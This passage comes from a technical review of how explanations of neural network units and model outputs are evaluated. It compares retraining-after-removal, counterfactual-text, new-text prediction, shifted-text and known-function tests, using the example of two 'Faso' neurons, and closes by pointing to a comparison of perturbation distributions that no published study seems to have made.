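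Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another distortion in ROAR. Some pixels on a kite may be stronger evidence for a different class, which gives them a negative score for "kite". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so these pixels stay, and the retrained network learns to recognise the kite from them. They therefore keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. Their fastest version retrains only the network's last layer on a tenth of the data, which takes about a hundredth of the time.

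They combined this test with one that removes the pixels with the largest scores, positive or negative, and measured the gap in accuracy between the two. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. On three small datasets, its gap was 20 to 72, compared with −1 to 26 for plain gradients. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works, because theory had led them to expect a larger gap for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients used the same blank values that the test put in place of removed pixels, so this reasoning is partly circular. Sharing those values doesn't guarantee a large gap, though, since on one transformer integrated gradients scored only 3, while a version with added noise scored 30.

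Full retraining replaces the unit under study, and fine-tuning on masked inputs changes it. Retraining only the last layer preserves the unit, but the unit still has not been trained on the altered images. A surrogate like the one Frye and colleagues trained could predict the unit's original activation from the remaining words, but it would predict almost as well without "United". Retraining therefore favors accounts that are true to the data, although the test is somewhat truer to the model when most of the network is kept fixed, as in Cai and colleagues' work.

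### Counterfactual text as the test

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, whose counts of improbable texts came up in the discussion of masks, made those counts in order to justify a test that keeps its inputs natural. It applies to next-word predictors that classify a text:

1. An explanation method ranks the tokens by how much they favour the model's label over the second most likely label.
2. The researchers mask the top 10 per cent, and a second language model, the editor, fills the gaps with words that suit the other label.
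3. They run the first model on the new text. If its label stays the same, they mask another 10 per cent, up to a limit of 50.
4. The method that needs the fewest changes counts as the most faithful.

They fine-tuned two Pythia models and GPT-J as editors. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, 1 to 3 per cent of the texts from the Pythia editors exceeded the threshold for improbable text, compared with 6 to 11 per cent of those from GPT-J. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked in film reviews, with the range across editors. Texts whose label never changed count as 50 per cent.

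| Explanation method | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 32–35% | 40–42% |
| Replacing one word's vector with zeros | 33–37% | 41–42% |
| Integrated gradients | 44–46% | 44–45% |
| Approximate Shapley values | 44–46% | 44% |
| Random ranking | 44–46% | 44–45% |

Zero vectors are unnatural inputs, but explanations made with them were among the best on natural text, so an explanation can do well on a realistic test without using realistic replacements. The Shapley values performed at about chance level, perhaps because computing them requires removing many words at once, though estimating them poorly could have the same effect. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random ranking for the instruction-tuned model.

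Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the choice of replacement affects how the methods rank. For the instruction-tuned model, rankings from any two editors correlated at 0.74 to 0.76 on average, but the editors' rankings correlated at only 0.48 to 0.57 with those from masking, deletion or blocked attention. For the fine-tuned model, all these correlations were at least 0.74. They conclude that realistic inputs matter most for models without task-specific training. The agreement between editors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three learned the same task in the same way and may prefer to change the same words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that an editor may also rely on the same shortcuts as the model being tested.

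To adapt the test to a unit, a researcher would train the editor to write text that doesn't activate it. Training would discourage the editor from putting "United" back, because the unit would stay active. But the editor couldn't naturally put another word before "Faso", so it couldn't distinguish neuron A, which fires on "Faso" after any word, from neuron B, which fires on "Faso" only after "Burkina". The test favors accounts that are true to the data, including plausible texts that may be missing from the original collection.

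### Predicting activations on new text

A more direct test measures how well an account predicts the unit's activation on text that was not used to produce the account. Neuron to Graph's F1 scores come from such a test. It requires no removal rule, so it avoids the circularity. If the test texts are a fair sample of ordinary text, a good score means the account is true to the data.

The measure used to compare predictions with activations still matters. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures give the same score even after massive changes to the labels that say where a concept occurs. For example, if an account already covers every text on which the "except" neuron fires, widening it to "any word at all" leaves recall at 1.

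Ordinary text can also lack the cases needed to test a description. *ContextBench* (2025) describes an SAE feature whose strongest examples in a text collection were mostly about recent celebrities. An automated search for fluent text that activates the feature produced higher activations with text about famous people from the past. A description such as "recent celebrities" could score well on more text from the same collection and still be too narrow.

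Deliberately shifted text addresses this by separating things that usually occur together. For example, the descriptions "Faso" and "Faso after Burkina" both predict neuron B's activations perfectly on ordinary text. But on 100 texts with "Faso" after other words, the first predicts 100 activations and B produces none. Testing on such text favors accounts that are true to the model, at least for the inputs the shift covers. The sentences Ma and colleagues had a language model write, such as the one about wiping a table, show that shifted text can also be perfectly natural.

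However, the researcher has to choose the shift, and this choice can bring the circularity back. An account built from the unit's responses to random words has an advantage on a test that also uses random words. A fairer test would use changes that weren't used to build either account, such as rewritten sentences or texts from another collection.

### Units with a known function

The remaining option is to build a unit whose function is known and check whether each method recovers it. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that artificial data are not enough, because a trained model may not use the inputs that determine the label. The model must also be built by hand. For example, someone could wire neurons A and B into a small network and test whether an explanation gives "Burkina" credit only for B.

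Testing on a handmade unit rewards accounts that are true to the model, so conditional replacement is wrong by definition whenever it credits an unused word. Such a test also can't show how often trained units respond erratically to strange inputs, because a handmade unit does so only if it was designed to. Planted pathways have the same limit.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a larger artificial benchmark, a synthetic model with 16,384 known directions, to check whether common quality scores rise when an SAE recovers those directions more accurately. The same method could test whether a faithfulness score is reliable. But the known directions describe activations, not which parts of a text produce them, so the benchmark can't be used to compare ways of replacing words.

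The table compares the criteria by whether they can tell neuron A from neuron B.

| Criterion | Tells A from B | Rewards being true to |
|---|---|---|
| Removing top-ranked words | With random words, but not with likely substitutes | Whatever the replacement rule favours |
| Retraining after removal | No | The data |
| Counterfactual text | No | The data |
| Ordinary new text | No | The data |
| Shifted text | Yes, if it separates "Burkina" from "Faso" | The model, on the inputs tested |
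| Known function | Yes | The model |

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have varied only the perturbation distribution while keeping the units and the explanation method fixed. The closest work explains model outputs rather than individual units. In the retraining test by Pham and colleagues, deletion had only one significant lead over BERT's substitutes, and it was small. Removing the top 10 per cent of words from film reviews gave an accuracy of 74.6 per cent when deletion scores ranked the words and 76.2 per cent when BERT scores did, compared with 89.2 per cent when the words were removed at random.

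*ReAGent* (2024) reports a similar comparison for six next-word predictors. The method finds important words by replacing them with RoBERTa's suggestions. Using random words as replacements, or random words of the same part of speech, did not give consistently more faithful explanations than using RoBERTa's, but RoBERTa's words needed fewer steps. Covert and colleagues also studied model outputs, and combined five removal rules with several ways of summarising the effects. Ma and colleagues studied units and inserted words into the same features' inputs in eight ways, but they tested one proposed description and did not compare the accuracy of rival accounts.

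Existing methods would be enough to close this gap. A researcher could take a few hundred neurons and SAE features, score the same words by masking, random replacement and likely substitutes, and use the same rule to turn each set of scores into predictions. Testing those predictions on both ordinary and shifted text would show whether one kind of replacement gives the best predictions on both, or whether each does so only on the text it resembles.
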